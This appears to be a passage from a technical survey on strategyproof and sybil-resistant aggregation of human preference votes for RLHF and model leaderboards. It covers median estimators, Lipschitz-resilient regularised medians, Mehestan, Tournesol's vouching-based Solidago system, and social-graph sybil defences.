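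An annotator can gain by lying, as an example with two annotators and two features shows. The first annotator cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and the second cares only about the second feature, with weights (0, 1). Answer a has features (½, ½) and answer b has (¾, 0). If both annotators are honest, a method that maximises average reward chooses a, which gives each of them ½. If the first annotator claims weights of (1, −1), the method chooses b, which raises that annotator's reward to ¾ and lowers the other's to zero. The same lie can also succeed against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator.

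The damage can be much greater when most annotators have mild preferences. Suppose ten of eleven annotators give the first feature a weight of 0.1, the eleventh gives the second a weight of 1, and nobody cares about the third. Answer a has about one unit of the first feature. Answer b has slightly more than that of the third feature, plus 0.01 units of the second. The true total value is about 1 for a and 0.01 for b. But if the eleventh annotator falsely reports a weight of 1 on the third feature and none on the others, b appears to be worth slightly more than a. The method then chooses b and loses 99% of the possible welfare, while the liar gains only 0.01.

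### What strategyproofness can cost

Requiring strict strategyproofness doesn't solve the problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, regardless of the number of votes.

The proof models preference training as an election in which the candidates are all the possible answers to a single prompt. An annotator's reward is 1 for their favourite answer, just under 1 for their second choice and almost zero for the rest. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic, strategyproof voting rule either always follows one fixed voter or has at most two possible winners.

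A method that always follows the first annotator can choose an answer with a total reward of about 1 when another answer would give about k. This can happen when the first annotator's favourite is everybody else's last choice and their second choice is everybody else's favourite. If only two answers can ever win, everybody may consider both nearly worthless.

Randomized methods do no better. Gibbard proved that a strategyproof lottery must be a mixture of such rules. Suppose each annotator has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. That second choice gives a total reward of nearly k, but following a random annotator never selects it. If there are enough candidates, rules restricted to two of them rarely select it either.

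With thirteen annotators, the theorem allows a loss of twelve-thirteenths of the welfare. This is a worst case, and the proof requires at least three possible answers. With only two answers, A and B, a simple majority vote is strategyproof because nobody can help A by voting for B.

### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To avoid the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates), has five steps:

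1. Fit each annotator's feature weights to that annotator's votes by maximum likelihood.
2. Surround each estimate with a confidence region that is likely to contain the weights by which the annotator voted.
3. Pick one list of weights from each region and take their coordinate-wise median. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Rate each policy by its average reward under the least favourable of these medians.
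5. Choose the policy with the highest rating.

The pessimism in the fourth step prevents the method from choosing a policy that looks good only because the votes contain little information about it.

The first assumption is that rewards are weighted sums of known features. The second, the hyperrectangle condition, is that the average features a policy can produce form a box, so a policy can set each feature anywhere within its range without affecting the others. The best policy raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the median is negative, so the annotators are in effect voting on the direction of each feature. Exaggerating a weight has no effect, and misreporting a direction can only help the opposite direction win. With exact access to the reported weights, the method would be exactly strategyproof.

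This condition rules out the trade-off that made lying worthwhile in the two-annotator example, where more of the first feature meant less of the second. Real answers often have such trade-offs. For example, a very short answer cannot also be very detailed.

The method has to estimate the weights, so it is only approximately strategyproof. An annotator with a weak preference might exaggerate it to keep a chance error from reversing its direction. With d features, the possible gain for annotator i is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a constant times

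κ_i √( (d + log(k/δ)) / n ).

The factor κ_i measures how badly the annotator's comparisons cover the features that any policy might produce. It is large if, for example, the two answers in each comparison always have nearly the same length. Ordinary guarantees require good coverage only for the best policy, but here a lie could lead to many different policies, so coverage matters for all of them. Annotators cannot change κ_i through their votes because it depends only on which comparisons they received.

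If everybody is honest, the bound on lost welfare is, up to constants and logarithms,

√(d/k) + κ* k √(d/n),

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy for the annotator with the worst coverage. The first term reflects the difference between the median and the mean of the annotators' weights, and the second reflects errors in estimating those weights. The same bound holds if annotators exaggerate in ways that can never hurt them, since they still have no reason to misreport a direction.

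The second term grows with the number of annotators unless each annotator casts more votes. Ignoring constants and coverage, the two terms are equal when n = k³, or a billion votes each for 1,000 annotators. The factor k may come from the proof rather than the method, because the proof adds up all the annotators' errors, while a median cannot move by more than the largest single error.

The first term has a more serious problem, because it relies on the median weight approaching the mean as the number of annotators grows. This holds for symmetric distributions but not in general, although Kleine Buening and colleagues state it for any distribution without heavy tails. If 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1, the mean is −0.34 and the median is 0.1, however many annotators there are. The method then pushes the feature in the direction that lowers welfare. Proving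 that the method approaches the best policy therefore requires a further assumption, but proving that it is strategyproof does not.

Kleine Buening and colleagues ran no experiments. One could test such a method by searching for profitable lies, but An and Du warn, in work on auctions learned by neural networks, that a weak search can miss the best lie and make a method look safer than it is. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also gives only an approximate guarantee. It assumes that each group of annotators cares only about how often the model gives that group's favourite answer. Under its method, each group does best to report its true favourite and can gain only a limited amount by misreporting the rest.

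### When ordinary preference training is nearly strategyproof

Ordinary training on pooled votes can come close to being strategyproof under certain conditions. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the model meets the same mix of questions in use as in training. Under these assumptions, a model that chooses between answers with its fitted Bradley-Terry probabilities, instead of always giving the higher-scoring one, gives every annotator the same average reward as a lottery that follows the vote of a randomly drawn annotator on each question.

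In the thirteen-annotator example, the pooled fit gives A a 46% chance of beating B because 60 of the 130 votes were for A. An annotator who chose A seven times out of ten could raise this to 48% by always choosing A. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating always helps an annotator as long as votes are partly random. If all annotators always voted for their favourite, they could not exaggerate further, and voting for the other item would only hurt them. Pooled training therefore approaches a strategyproof rule as votes become more consistent. If the eight honest annotators who leaned towards A had always voted for it, A would have won 85–45 despite the attacker's forty votes.

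This is consistent with the earlier examples, where one lie could change the outcome completely because the method always chose the answer with the highest total. In the lottery, an annotator controls only their own share of the answers.

The bound on the difference between pooled training and the strategyproof rule depends on each annotator's closest question, the one with the smallest gap in reward. If that gap is m, the annotator's contribution to the bound is proportional to e^(−m), which is about 0.02 for a gap of 4 but 0.5 for the gap of 0.693 between A and B. A single close question is enough to make the bound weak, so the result is of little use for preference data in which people often choose between similar answers.

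The lottery also gives no protection against sybils. If four of thirteen accounts are sybils and every account has the same number of votes, the sybils control four-thirteenths of the answers. With median-based methods, however, a minority of accounts may not affect the choice at all.

### Too few votes for separate fits

The most practical objection to medians is that most annotators cast too few votes to fit a separate model to each one. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted feature weights separately to each annotator in four data sets and tested how well the fits predicted that annotator's other votes.

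| Data set | Features | Votes per annotator | Correct predictions | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 5 | 480 | 87.8% | 0.285 |
| Food donations | 7 | 45 | 79.5% | 0.447 |
| Answers by language models | 15 | 57 | 74.5% | 0.512 |
| Trolley problems | 20 | 69 | 60.1% | 1.005 |

The log loss is the average of −ln of the probability that the fit gave to the actual vote. A coin toss scores 0.693, and the fits for the trolley problems did worse. They usually predicted the right choice, but their probabilities were far too extreme. The ratio of votes to features matters more here than the number of votes, though some of the differences may arise because people are more consistent about some topics than others.

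Many annotators vote even less, including most of those in the Arena data that Liu and colleagues used. When each account casts one vote on a single pair, a median adds no protection, because no method can then tolerate more attackers than the pooled fit.

Recruiting more annotators doesn't solve this. If every annotator has a true gap of 0.693 and votes ten times, the median score tends to 0.762 as the number of annotators grows, because the median result is seven wins out of ten. With three votes each, it tends to 0.511. The mean tends to 0.696 with ten votes each, much closer to the true gap, but it has no resistance to attack.

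The operator could require a minimum number of votes per annotator, as Liu and colleagues did with a threshold of fifty, but this ignores most people. The operator could also describe items by a few shared features, so that each annotator has fewer unknown weights. A regularised median, which pulls the result towards zero when there is little evidence, reduces the influence of the first few accounts.

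Sparse votes also reduce the number of attackers needed to control a median. On a leaderboard with a hundred models, each account has compared only a few, and a model's median is taken over only the accounts that have judged it. If three honest accounts have judged a new model, four sybils can control its score, even if the site has thousands of honest visitors.

### Different scales and unequal stakes

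Scores fitted separately for each annotator may not share a scale. An annotator who notices small differences votes more consistently, and so has larger fitted gaps, than one who often guesses, even if both rank the items identically. This can change the order of several items, though not the sign of the median gap between two. The fits may also differ in their zero point. If each annotator's scores must sum to zero, an annotator who has compared only the two best models will give one of them a below-average score. Aligning annotators on the items they have in common and rescaling their scores can reduce both problems if there are enough shared items.

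A median also does not account for how strongly people feel. In the case with weights of 0.1 and −1, a strongly affected minority of 40% loses to a nearly indifferent majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a similar result for random dictatorship, a strategyproof rule that draws one annotator at random and follows their preferences. In the worst case, it achieves almost none of the possible welfare because it gives too little weight to a small group with much at stake.

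In their data, the losses are smaller but still substantial. Giving every annotator an equal chance reduced total reward below the highest attainable level by 16% for kidney allocation, 26% for language-model answers, 31% for food donations and 42% for trolley problems. The loss was larger where the annotators were more evenly divided. These figures do not measure the loss from using a median, which might be smaller. For example, if everybody cared equally about a question, following the majority would lose no reward, while a random annotator would sometimes choose the less popular side.

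The main reply to this objection is that annotators gain nothing by exaggerating if the method ignores how strong their preferences are. In pairwise votes, a strong preference looks like a consistent one, and anyone can vote consistently, so a method that gives more weight to strong preferences also gives more weight to people who pretend to have them. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider guaranteeing every annotator a minimum reward instead. This removed the most severe losses in their data on language-model answers, but a few annotators whose guarantees were hard to meet accounted for most of the loss to everyone else. The guarantee also depends on what people report, so it could again reward those who overstate how much they would lose.

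### Enough accounts still win

Strategyproofness concerns an annotator who votes from one account, and it does not stop that person from opening others. In the small example, the median raises the number of ten-vote accounts needed for a tie from three to eight, which is useful only if accounts are hard to open.

The protection is also much weaker when honest opinion is nearly even. If 510 of 1,000 honest accounts favour A and 490 favour B, twenty false accounts favouring B bring the median to the border between the two sides. If 900 favour A, 800 false accounts are needed. The median, like the pooled fit, is therefore easiest to manipulate on close comparisons.

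A median can even reduce the number of votes an attack needs. If the attacker spreads the same forty votes for B over forty accounts instead of four, the pooled gap is still −0.154, but the median falls to −1.10 because the false accounts now outnumber the nine honest ones. Requiring at least ten votes per account would limit the attacker to four accounts again, unless they cast more votes.

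## Limiting the influence of each account and each person

A median fails when an item has few honest judges, and some new items have none. A single account can also move the median far, as the ninth attacker did in the small example.

In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) therefore aim instead to guarantee a limit on how far any account can move any score, whether or not most accounts are honest.

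### Lipschitz resilience

A method is L-Lipschitz resilient if, for every possible set of inputs, every account n and every item a,

|score of a with all accounts − score of a without account n| ≤ L.

Removing any one account changes the score by at most L, so F false accounts can move it by at most F·L. If accounts have weights, an account of weight w can move the score by at most w·L. The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes.

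Lipschitz resilience limits the possible damage to an amount that grows steadily with the number of false accounts and does not depend on the number of honest ones. Unlike a breakdown point, it involves no threshold.

Neither the mean nor the median has this property, however many people vote. For the median, suppose half the accounts give an item a low score and the other half give it a high one. Adding one account to either half moves the median to that half's score. The two scores can be any distance apart, so no fixed L bounds the change in every case.

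### The regularised median

Allouah and colleagues repair the median by adding one term. If θ_n is the score from account n, their quadratically regularised median is the value of z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ_n |z − θ_n|.

Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. As with the geometric median, the result can be thought of as a balance of forces. Each account pulls z towards its own score with a force of 1, and the first term pulls z towards zero with a force of z/L. A new account changes the total force by at most 1. Moving z by L changes the pull towards zero by 1, which is enough to restore the balance. The other accounts' pulls can only reduce the distance needed, so no account can move the result by more than L.

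With L = 0.1, the pull towards zero is 10z, and the nine honest annotators' scores give a result of 0.368. Just below that value, eight scores pull up and one pulls down, a net force of 7 against a pull towards zero of 3.7. Just above it, the net upward force is only 1, so z goes no higher. When the attacker's four accounts join, eight scores pull up and five pull down, and the net force of 3 balances 10z at z = 0.30. The attack moves the result by 0.068, less than the guaranteed maximum of 0.4.

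| Attacking accounts | Ordinary median | Regularised median, L = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.762 | 0.368 |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.300 |
| 7 | 0.184 | 0 |
| 9 | −1.522 | 0 |
| 10 | −3.045 | −0.100 |
| 20 | −3.045 | −1.100 |

The regularised median reaches zero with the seventh attacker, one account sooner than the ordinary median, but it stays there through the ninth. From the tenth on, each account lowers it by only 0.1.

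The drawback is shrinkage towards zero. Even without an attack, the result is 0.368 instead of the honest median of 0.762. Allouah and colleagues prove that the regularised median is never further from zero than the ordinary median and never has the opposite sign. The shrinkage fades as honest annotators join, because their combined pull grows while the pull towards zero stays the same. With 72 honest annotators, eight times as many, and the same mix of records, the result would be 0.762.

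The extra term works much like the imaginary votes that Meir and colleagues add for the status quo, except that the number of votes depends on the result. The term is equivalent to three accounts at a gap of 0.30 and about seven at 0.693. An item therefore needs a clear surplus of supporters before its score can move far from zero.

The regularised median helps most with new items. Suppose three honest accounts each give a new model a score of 0.762 and four sybils each give it −3.045. The ordinary median is −3.045. The regularised median is −0.1, compared with 0.3 without the sybils. The sybils moved the score by 0.4, the most they could, and changed its sign, but they could not push the model to the bottom of the ranking.

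Choosing L is difficult when items have similar scores. At L = 0.1, each account can shift a score by up to about 17 points on the Elo scale, so three accounts could together shift it by as much as the gap between the first and fiftieth models on Arena, though they would normally have far less effect on a model with thousands of voters. If L were reduced to 0.01, an item would need a surplus of about 70 accounts to reach a score of 0.693.

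### A mean with the same limit

Sometimes a method needs an average instead of a median. For this purpose, Allouah and colleagues define the Lipschitz-robustified mean. With N scores, it works in three steps:

1. Compute the regularised median with L/4 in place of L.
2. Draw an interval around it that extends L·N/4 in each direction, and move every score outside the interval to its nearer end.
3. Take the ordinary mean.

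Removing one account changes the width of the interval, its centre and the list of scores in the mean. These changes move the result by at most L/4, L/4 and L/2 respectively, so by at most L in total.

The interval widens as more accounts take part. If all scores lie between −Δ and Δ, the interval contains them all once N is at least 8Δ/L, and the result then equals the ordinary mean. The method does not require knowing Δ in advance.

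With L = 0.1, the nine honest scores give 0.34, and adding the four attackers lowers this to 0.16, so A still wins. With twenty times as many accounts of each kind, 180 honest and 80 false, the interval would contain every score, and the result would be the ordinary mean, −0.488, with B ahead. This doesn't break the guarantee, which allows 80 accounts to move the score by up to 8. Because the guarantee limits the influence of a given number of accounts, it gives little protection against an attacker who controls a fixed share of a large population. The regularised median would still be 0.368, because with many accounts it behaves like an ordinary median.

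### Putting annotators on a common scale

Stretching each annotator's separately fitted scores to run from 0 to 1 puts them on a common scale, but it can erase differences between items judged by different annotators. Suppose the true scores of the items are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each annotator judges items 1 and 2 and one other. That other item always gets a score of 1, whether it is item 10 or item 1,000. Allouah and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods fails in this way if each annotator's scores are rescaled without using anyone else's.

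Their own method, Mehestan, compares annotators with one another:

1. Stretch each annotator's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For every two annotators who gave different scores to the same two items, compare the gaps between those items. The robustified mean of the resulting ratios gives each annotator a scaling factor.
3. Compare the rescaled scores on shared items, and use another robustified mean to shift each annotator up or down.
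4. Take the regularised median of the adjusted scores for each item.

Allouah and colleagues illustrate the problem with four items whose true scores are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the annotators score the first three items as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half score the last three as 0, 4 and 6. Stretching each group's scores to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, ⅓ and 1 in the first group and 0, ⅔ and 1 in the second. Both groups scored the two middle items, and the gap between those items is now ⅔ in each group, so no further scaling is needed. But the first group's scores for these items are higher by ⅓. Lowering all the first group's scores by ⅙ and raising all the second group's by ⅙ gives the four items scores of −⅙, ⅙, ⅚ and 1⅙, whose gaps have the correct ratio of 1 : 2 : 1.

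Comparing annotators creates a new risk, because false accounts could try to shrink an honest annotator's scale until that person seems indifferent. The robustified means limit how far they can do this. Each step uses L/7 so that an account's combined effect on a score, through the scaling factors, the shifts and the final median, does not exceed L.

If all annotators agree except for their scales, Mehestan recovers the true scores up to a common scale and shift. The theorem requires every two annotators to have scored at least two items in common, with different scores. Each item also needs at least

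(8/L) × (largest gap between items / smallest gap)²

raters. With L = 0.1, this is 1,280 raters per item in the four-item example. The proof appears to use L where the algorithm uses L/7, so the correct number may be seven times as high. In either case, a stronger limit on attackers means that more honest people must take part.

In simulations, Mehestan recovered the true scores well when annotators judged enough items, while the median of stretched scores did not. The simulations had 150 annotators, who scored some of 300 items. The honest annotators agreed on the true scores but used different scales, and half of them skipped the best items while the other half skipped the worst. When annotators judged very few items, the simpler median did better, because Mehestan had too few shared items to compare.

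In another test, each honest annotator scored about 8% of the items, and the false accounts were exact copies of one another that gave every item a random score. Mehestan with L = 0.1 was clearly more accurate than a version with no limit, whose scaling step the false accounts could manipulate. Without an attack, the limit reduced accuracy only slightly. The false accounts did not try to promote a particular item, so the test gives little evidence about targeted attacks.

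### Trust from vouching

A limit of L per account still lets a person with 1,000 accounts move a score by 1,000 L. To limit each person's influence, an operator has to limit the total weight of the accounts that one person can control. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tournesol, a video-rating platform, does this. The system first gives every user a trust score between 0 and 1, then uses trust to set voting rights, which are each account's weight in the final scores. It fits a generalised Bradley–Terry model to each user's comparisons, puts the fits on a common scale with an adapted version of Mehestan, and combines them with an estimator related to the regularised median.

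Trust starts with pretrusted users. On Tournesol, these are people with an email address from a domain where nobody can easily open many accounts. An address at the World Health Organization would qualify, but one from a free provider such as Proton would not. Users can also vouch for one another.

If every vouch passed on a fixed amount of trust, one person could create unlimited trust by vouching for many false accounts. If users instead had to divide a fixed amount among the people they vouched for, a second vouch would halve the value of the first, and they might stop vouching. Solidago uses a compromise called a sink vouch. It treats each user as having also vouched for five imaginary people, so each of k real vouches has a weight of 1/(5 + k). A second vouch lowers the weight of the first only from 1/6 to 1/7, and the total weight of a user's real vouches is always below 1.

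The system computes trust by repeating the update

trust of v ← min{ pretrust of v + β Σ_u V_uv × trust of u, 1 },

where pretrust is 1 for pretrusted users and 0 for everyone else, V_uv is the weight of u's vouch for v, and Tournesol sets β to 0.8. A pretrusted user who vouches for one colleague gives that colleague a trust of 0.8/6 = 0.13. Someone without pretrust would need eight such vouches to reach full trust. The minimum in the formula clips trust at 1, which stops popular users from accumulating more. A user has no trust at all unless a chain of vouches leads to them from a pretrusted user.

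Hoang and colleagues prove that adding or removing one user's vouches changes the trust of all users together by at most

β/(1 − β)

times that user's own trust, measured without those vouches. The user passes on at most a share β of their trust, the recipients pass on at most a share β of that, and the sum β + β² + β³ + … equals β/(1 − β). With β = 0.8, this is 4. A dishonest pretrusted user can therefore control at most five units of trust, one of their own and four on false accounts. Opening more accounts does not raise this limit. In practice the sink vouches absorb much of the trust. Ten false accounts that receive vouches directly from a pretrusted user, and do not vouch for each other, get only 0.53 units in total.

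### Voting rights

If voting rights were equal to trust, newcomers without vouches would have no influence. Tournesol's users wanted them to have some, so Solidago sets aside a limited amount of extra weight for each video. It chooses a minimum voting right w_min such that

Σ max(w_min − trust of u, 0) = 2 + 0.1 × (total trust of the video's raters),

where the sum runs over everybody who rated the video. Each rater's voting right is then their trust or w_min, whichever is larger. The minimum can't exceed 1, so if there are only a few untrusted raters, they may all have full voting rights.

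Suppose the nine honest annotators in the small example are fully trusted and the attacker's accounts have no trust. The attacker's accounts then share the extra weight of 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.9 units. Four false accounts get 0.725 units each and forty get 0.0725 each, so opening 36 more accounts does not increase the attacker's total weight. With these weights and L = 0.1, the regularised median is 0.368 in both cases, the same as without an attack. If every account had a weight of 1, forty attackers would lower it to −3.045.

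The protection is weaker if no trusted account has rated the video. The untrusted accounts then share two units, and an attacker with most of the accounts decides whether the score is positive or negative. But two units can move the score at most 0.2 from zero when L = 0.1. Tournesol displays scores on a scale from −100 to 100, where 0.2 becomes 19.6, and it recommends only videos that score at least 20. Untrusted accounts alone therefore can't get a video recommended, however many there are.

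Hoang and colleagues note that a recommendation requires at least three contributors, since no account has a voting right above 1. However, one trusted person with two extra accounts counts as three contributors.

Tournesol's final step aims for the 20th percentile of the users' scores rather than the median, to favour videos that nearly everybody likes over those that half the users love and the other half hate. Individual scores based on few comparisons have less influence.

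### How well Solidago works

Hoang and colleagues tested Solidago on simulated communities of 30 users and 50 items. Trustworthy users had similar preferences, while untrustworthy ones scored items in the opposite way. The researchers varied the share of trustworthy users from 1% to 100%. With a small L, Solidago's scores still correlated positively with the true scores when most users were untrustworthy, but a larger L gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy.

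The attack in this test was fairly easy to resist. Only trustworthy users could be pretrusted, and untrustworthy users vouched only for each other, so no chain of vouches led from a pretrusted user to an untrustworthy one, and the untrustworthy users all had zero trust. The simulation did not include a corrupt pretrusted user or an honest one who vouched for an untrustworthy user.

A second simulation examined users who prefer to rate good videos, which makes an average rated video look no better than an unrated one. The scores became less accurate as this bias grew, particularly when the limit in the scaling step was strict enough to prevent almost all rescaling. Tournesol also shifts the zero point to allow for the bias, assuming that 15% of rated videos are worse than a random YouTube video.

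Tournesol has used Solidago since September 2023. By the time Hoang and colleagues wrote, more than 10,000 users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos, so Solidago can run at that scale, although an update took 40 minutes. How well it resists attacks on Tournesol is unknown, because nobody knows the correct scores or how many accounts were fake. The researchers report that several active users welcomed the change, but they did not survey users systematically.

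Hoang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no guarantee for the whole system. They prove limits for its main parts, but an account can affect a score in several ways at once. For example, when a false account rates a video, it takes voting rights from every other untrusted rater.

### Vote caps

A cap on the number of votes per account is much simpler. It needs only account labels, and it stops a single very active visitor from dominating. The operator can discard votes above the cap or, to lose less information, scale down all of an account's votes so that their total weight equals the cap. A separate cap for each item also prevents an account from using all its allowed votes on one new model.

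Caps are effective only if accounts are hard to open. In the earlier leaderboard example, a hundred extra votes raised a new model's score by 32 Elo points. If each account could cast only ten votes on that model, the attacker would need ten accounts instead of one to cast those hundred votes.

With a cap, the pooled fit can have Lipschitz resilience if it also includes a quadratic penalty like the regularised median's. Each vote pulls on the gap with a force of at most 1, so an account with ten votes pulls with at most 10. The penalty z²/0.02 then ensures that no account moves the gap by more than 0.1. In the small example, however, this fit gives 0.12 without the attackers and −0.04 with them, so B wins. The regularised median with the same guarantee gives 0.30. Limiting each account's influence does not ensure the right winner, because a unanimous account still pulls harder than an honest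 one that is divided.

### Social graphs and identity checks

Researchers studied sybils in file-sharing networks and online reputation systems long before anyone used votes to rank language models. Mohaisen and Kim (2013), in *The Sybil Attacks and Defenses*, survey this work, including methods based on social graphs, which record who knows whom. An attacker can create any number of false accounts and link them to one another, but each link to an honest person, called an attack edge, requires that person's cooperation. If there are few attack edges, the false accounts as a group are only weakly connected to everyone else.

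SybilGuard and SybilLimit detect such regions with random walks on the graph. Walks from two honest people are likely to cross, while a walk that starts among false accounts tends to stay there. In Mohaisen and Kim's comparison, the number of false accounts accepted per attack edge grows with √n log n for SybilGuard and log n for SybilLimit, where n is the number of people in the network. For a million people, these are about 14,000 and 14, ignoring constant factors.

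SumUp applies the idea to votes. A trusted vote collector gives each link in the graph a limited capacity, which is larger near the collector. A vote counts only if it can reach the collector along a path with spare capacity, and it uses some of that capacity. False accounts behind one attack edge can therefore cast only a roughly constant number of votes that count, however many accounts there are. If the attacker in the small example had one honest friend and each account cast one vote, most of the four votes might not count.

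All of these methods assume that attack edges are scarce and honest people are well connected. Mohaisen and Kim report that many real social networks are less well connected than the methods require. They also cite experiments in which the methods ranked people mainly by how closely they were connected to a trusted person. A small community with few outside contacts can therefore look like a group of sybils. Visitors to a public leaderboard usually don't know each other, so there is no social graph to use.

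Identity checks directly limit how many accounts each person can have. According to Mohaisen and Kim, certification by a trusted central authority is potentially the only method that can eliminate sybils completely. The authority must be able to match each account to a different person, and users must be willing to prove who they are.

Weaker checks make an attack harder but don't prevent it. Limiting accounts per internet address does little against someone who controls many hijacked computers. Puzzles meant to require a human don't stop one person from solving several, and an attacker can show them to visitors of another website and use their answers. Mohaisen and Kim point out that even a successful limit may not be enough if only about 1% of users vote on an item, since a few false accounts can then outvote them.

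| Defence | What it limits | What it assumes | How attackers can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote cap | Votes per account | Accounts are hard to open | Open more accounts |
| Regularised median | Effect of each account on each score | Accounts are hard to open | Open more accounts |
| Trust from vouching | Total weight that one person can pass on | Pretrusted users are honest and vouch carefully | Corrupt or deceive trusted users |
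| SumUp | Votes per link to honest people | Such links are scarce | Befriend more honest people |
| Identity check | Accounts per person | An authority can tell people apart | Buy or steal verified accounts |

An operator can combine identity checks or vouching, which limit how much weight one person controls, with the regularised median, which limits the effect of that weight.

### Newcomers, gatekeepers and stolen accounts

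Any rule that gives unknown accounts less weight also affects honest newcomers. On a video with nine fully trusted raters, a single honest newcomer has a full voting right of 1. If forty false accounts then rate the same video, the newcomer's voting right drops to 2.9/41 = 0.07. The attacker gains little influence over the score but takes away most of the newcomer's. Newcomers can regain voting rights by finding trusted people to vouch for them, which is easiest for those who already know some.

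The rules also give power to whoever chooses the pretrusted users. Accepting certain email domains favours people who work or study at the institutions that own them. Tournesol lets up to 100 of its most active users, each with a trust of at least 0.1, set the scale for everybody else. If these groups share a political outlook, the scores may reflect it, even if nobody cheats. Hoang and colleagues suspect that Tournesol's contributors are far from representative. They consider giving extra weight to groups with few contributors, but warn that attackers would then claim to belong to those groups.

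Privacy conflicts with several of these defences. An identity check can connect a person's name with their votes, and a public list of vouches reveals who knows whom. Some votes are sensitive, such as one for a video that criticises the voter's employer. Solidago lets people rate videos privately, but halves the weight of those ratings because outsiders cannot check them for signs of manipulation. This gives less influence to people who rate privately because they fear retaliation.

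Lipschitz resilience can help protect voters' privacy, since a score that no account can move far also reveals little about any one account. Allouah and colleagues propose adding random noise in proportion to L, so that observers cannot tell with confidence whether a particular person voted. At a common level of protection (ε = 1 in differential privacy), L = 0.1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 0.14, or 25 Elo points, on a single published score. Publishing many scores together requires more noise because it reveals more. On a leaderboard with closely matched models, the noise would often change the order.

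None of these methods can detect when someone else takes over an honest user's account. An attacker who steals a pretrusted Tournesol account gets its full unit of trust and can pass up to four more units to false accounts. An attacker can also pay real people to vote as instructed, without creating any false accounts. If the operator discovers a stolen account and removes its pretrust, the next update also removes any trust that depended on it. Until then, the damage is limited to L times the voting rights the attacker controls, apart from indirect effects on other people's weights and scales.

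## What robustness costs in statistical precision

A robust method can cost precision in three ways. Its results may vary more from one sample of honest votes to the next, they may be biased, or the method may need data that are expensive to collect, such as account labels, repeated votes by the same people or trusted answers. (The welfare that strategyproof methods can lose is a separate matter, since it depends on whose preferences count.)

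Maximum likelihood is again the baseline. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that the worst-case error of maximum likelihood on honest votes is the smallest possible up to a constant factor.

### Variance and bias on honest votes

Statisticians usually quote efficiencies for normally distributed data. For such scores, the median has a large-sample efficiency of 2/π, or 0.64, relative to the mean, so it needs 57% more annotators to reach the same standard error. The trimmed mean has an efficiency of 0.94 if it drops a tenth of the scores from each end, and 0.84 if it drops a quarter from each end. Huber's estimator has an efficiency of 0.95 if it limits the influence of scores more than 1.345 standard deviations from the centre.

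These figures assume that the scores are normally distributed. If the scores follow a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the median has half the variance of the mean.

A score fitted to ten votes can take only eleven values, so we calculate the small example separately. Suppose nine honest annotators share a true gap of 0.693, each votes ten times, and we repeat the poll many times. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variance.

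| Method | Average gap | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Mean of the nine scores | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Median of the nine scores | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Regularised median, L = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The median's efficiency, measured by squared error, is about 0.65, close to its value under a normal distribution. The regularised median varies least from poll to poll but has the largest error, because it shrinks the gap towards zero. Judged by standard error alone, it would look like the most precise of the four.

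More data reduce variance but do not always reduce bias. As more honest accounts join, the regularised median's shrinkage fades, but the bias from trimming votes remains. For example, dropping the least probable tenth of the honest votes raises the estimated score gap from 0.693 to 1.050, regardless of the number of votes.

### When more votes stop helping

When some accounts are false, the error of a robust method usually has two parts. Suppose N accounts each supply one score, honest scores vary around the truth with standard deviation σ, and attackers control a share ε of the accounts. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives the squared error of the median for normal data. If ε is below one fifth, it is at most a constant times

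σ² (1/N + ε²).

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as more accounts join. The second comes from contamination and doesn't depend on N. When ε is between a fifth and a half, the squared error instead grows like σ² ln(1/(1 − 2ε)), and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. This expression is 1.6σ² when ε is 40%, 3.9σ² at 49% and infinite at 50%.

Recruiting more annotators stops being worthwhile roughly when the median's standard error falls to the size of the shift caused by false accounts. If a tenth of the accounts always give the lowest score, they shift the median by 0.14σ. The median's standard error is 1.25σ/√N, which falls to 0.14σ at about 80 accounts. Beyond that, contamination is the larger part of the error. The threshold is about 9,800 accounts if only 1% are false, and about five at the attacker's 31% in the small example.

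This assumes that attackers keep the same share of a growing population. If they instead have a fixed number F of the N accounts, then ε = F/N. The error from contamination then shrinks faster than sampling error as N grows, and falls below it once N exceeds about F².

Asking each annotator for more votes also helps, because it reduces σ. With ten votes each, σ is about 0.67, and attackers with a tenth of the accounts shift the median by 0.09. With a hundred votes each, they shift it by 0.03. This does not help the pooled fit if the attackers also cast ten times as many votes. With 31% of the votes, they lower its gap by 0.85 regardless of the total number of votes.

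*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) derives the same pattern for models trained on many machines, some of which may send false results. One of its methods lets every machine fit its own data and takes the coordinate-wise median of the fits, which is how a median of per-annotator scores works. With m machines, n data points on each and a false share α, the error is of the order of

α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n.

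The first term is contamination, the second is sampling error, and the third is bias. In the small example, this bias makes the median score of honest annotators with ten votes each tend to 0.762, an error of 0.069. With a hundred votes each, the error would be 0.008. The formula applies to quadratic losses, so it is only an analogy for Bradley-Terry scores, but the error in the example shrinks at about the rate the formula gives.

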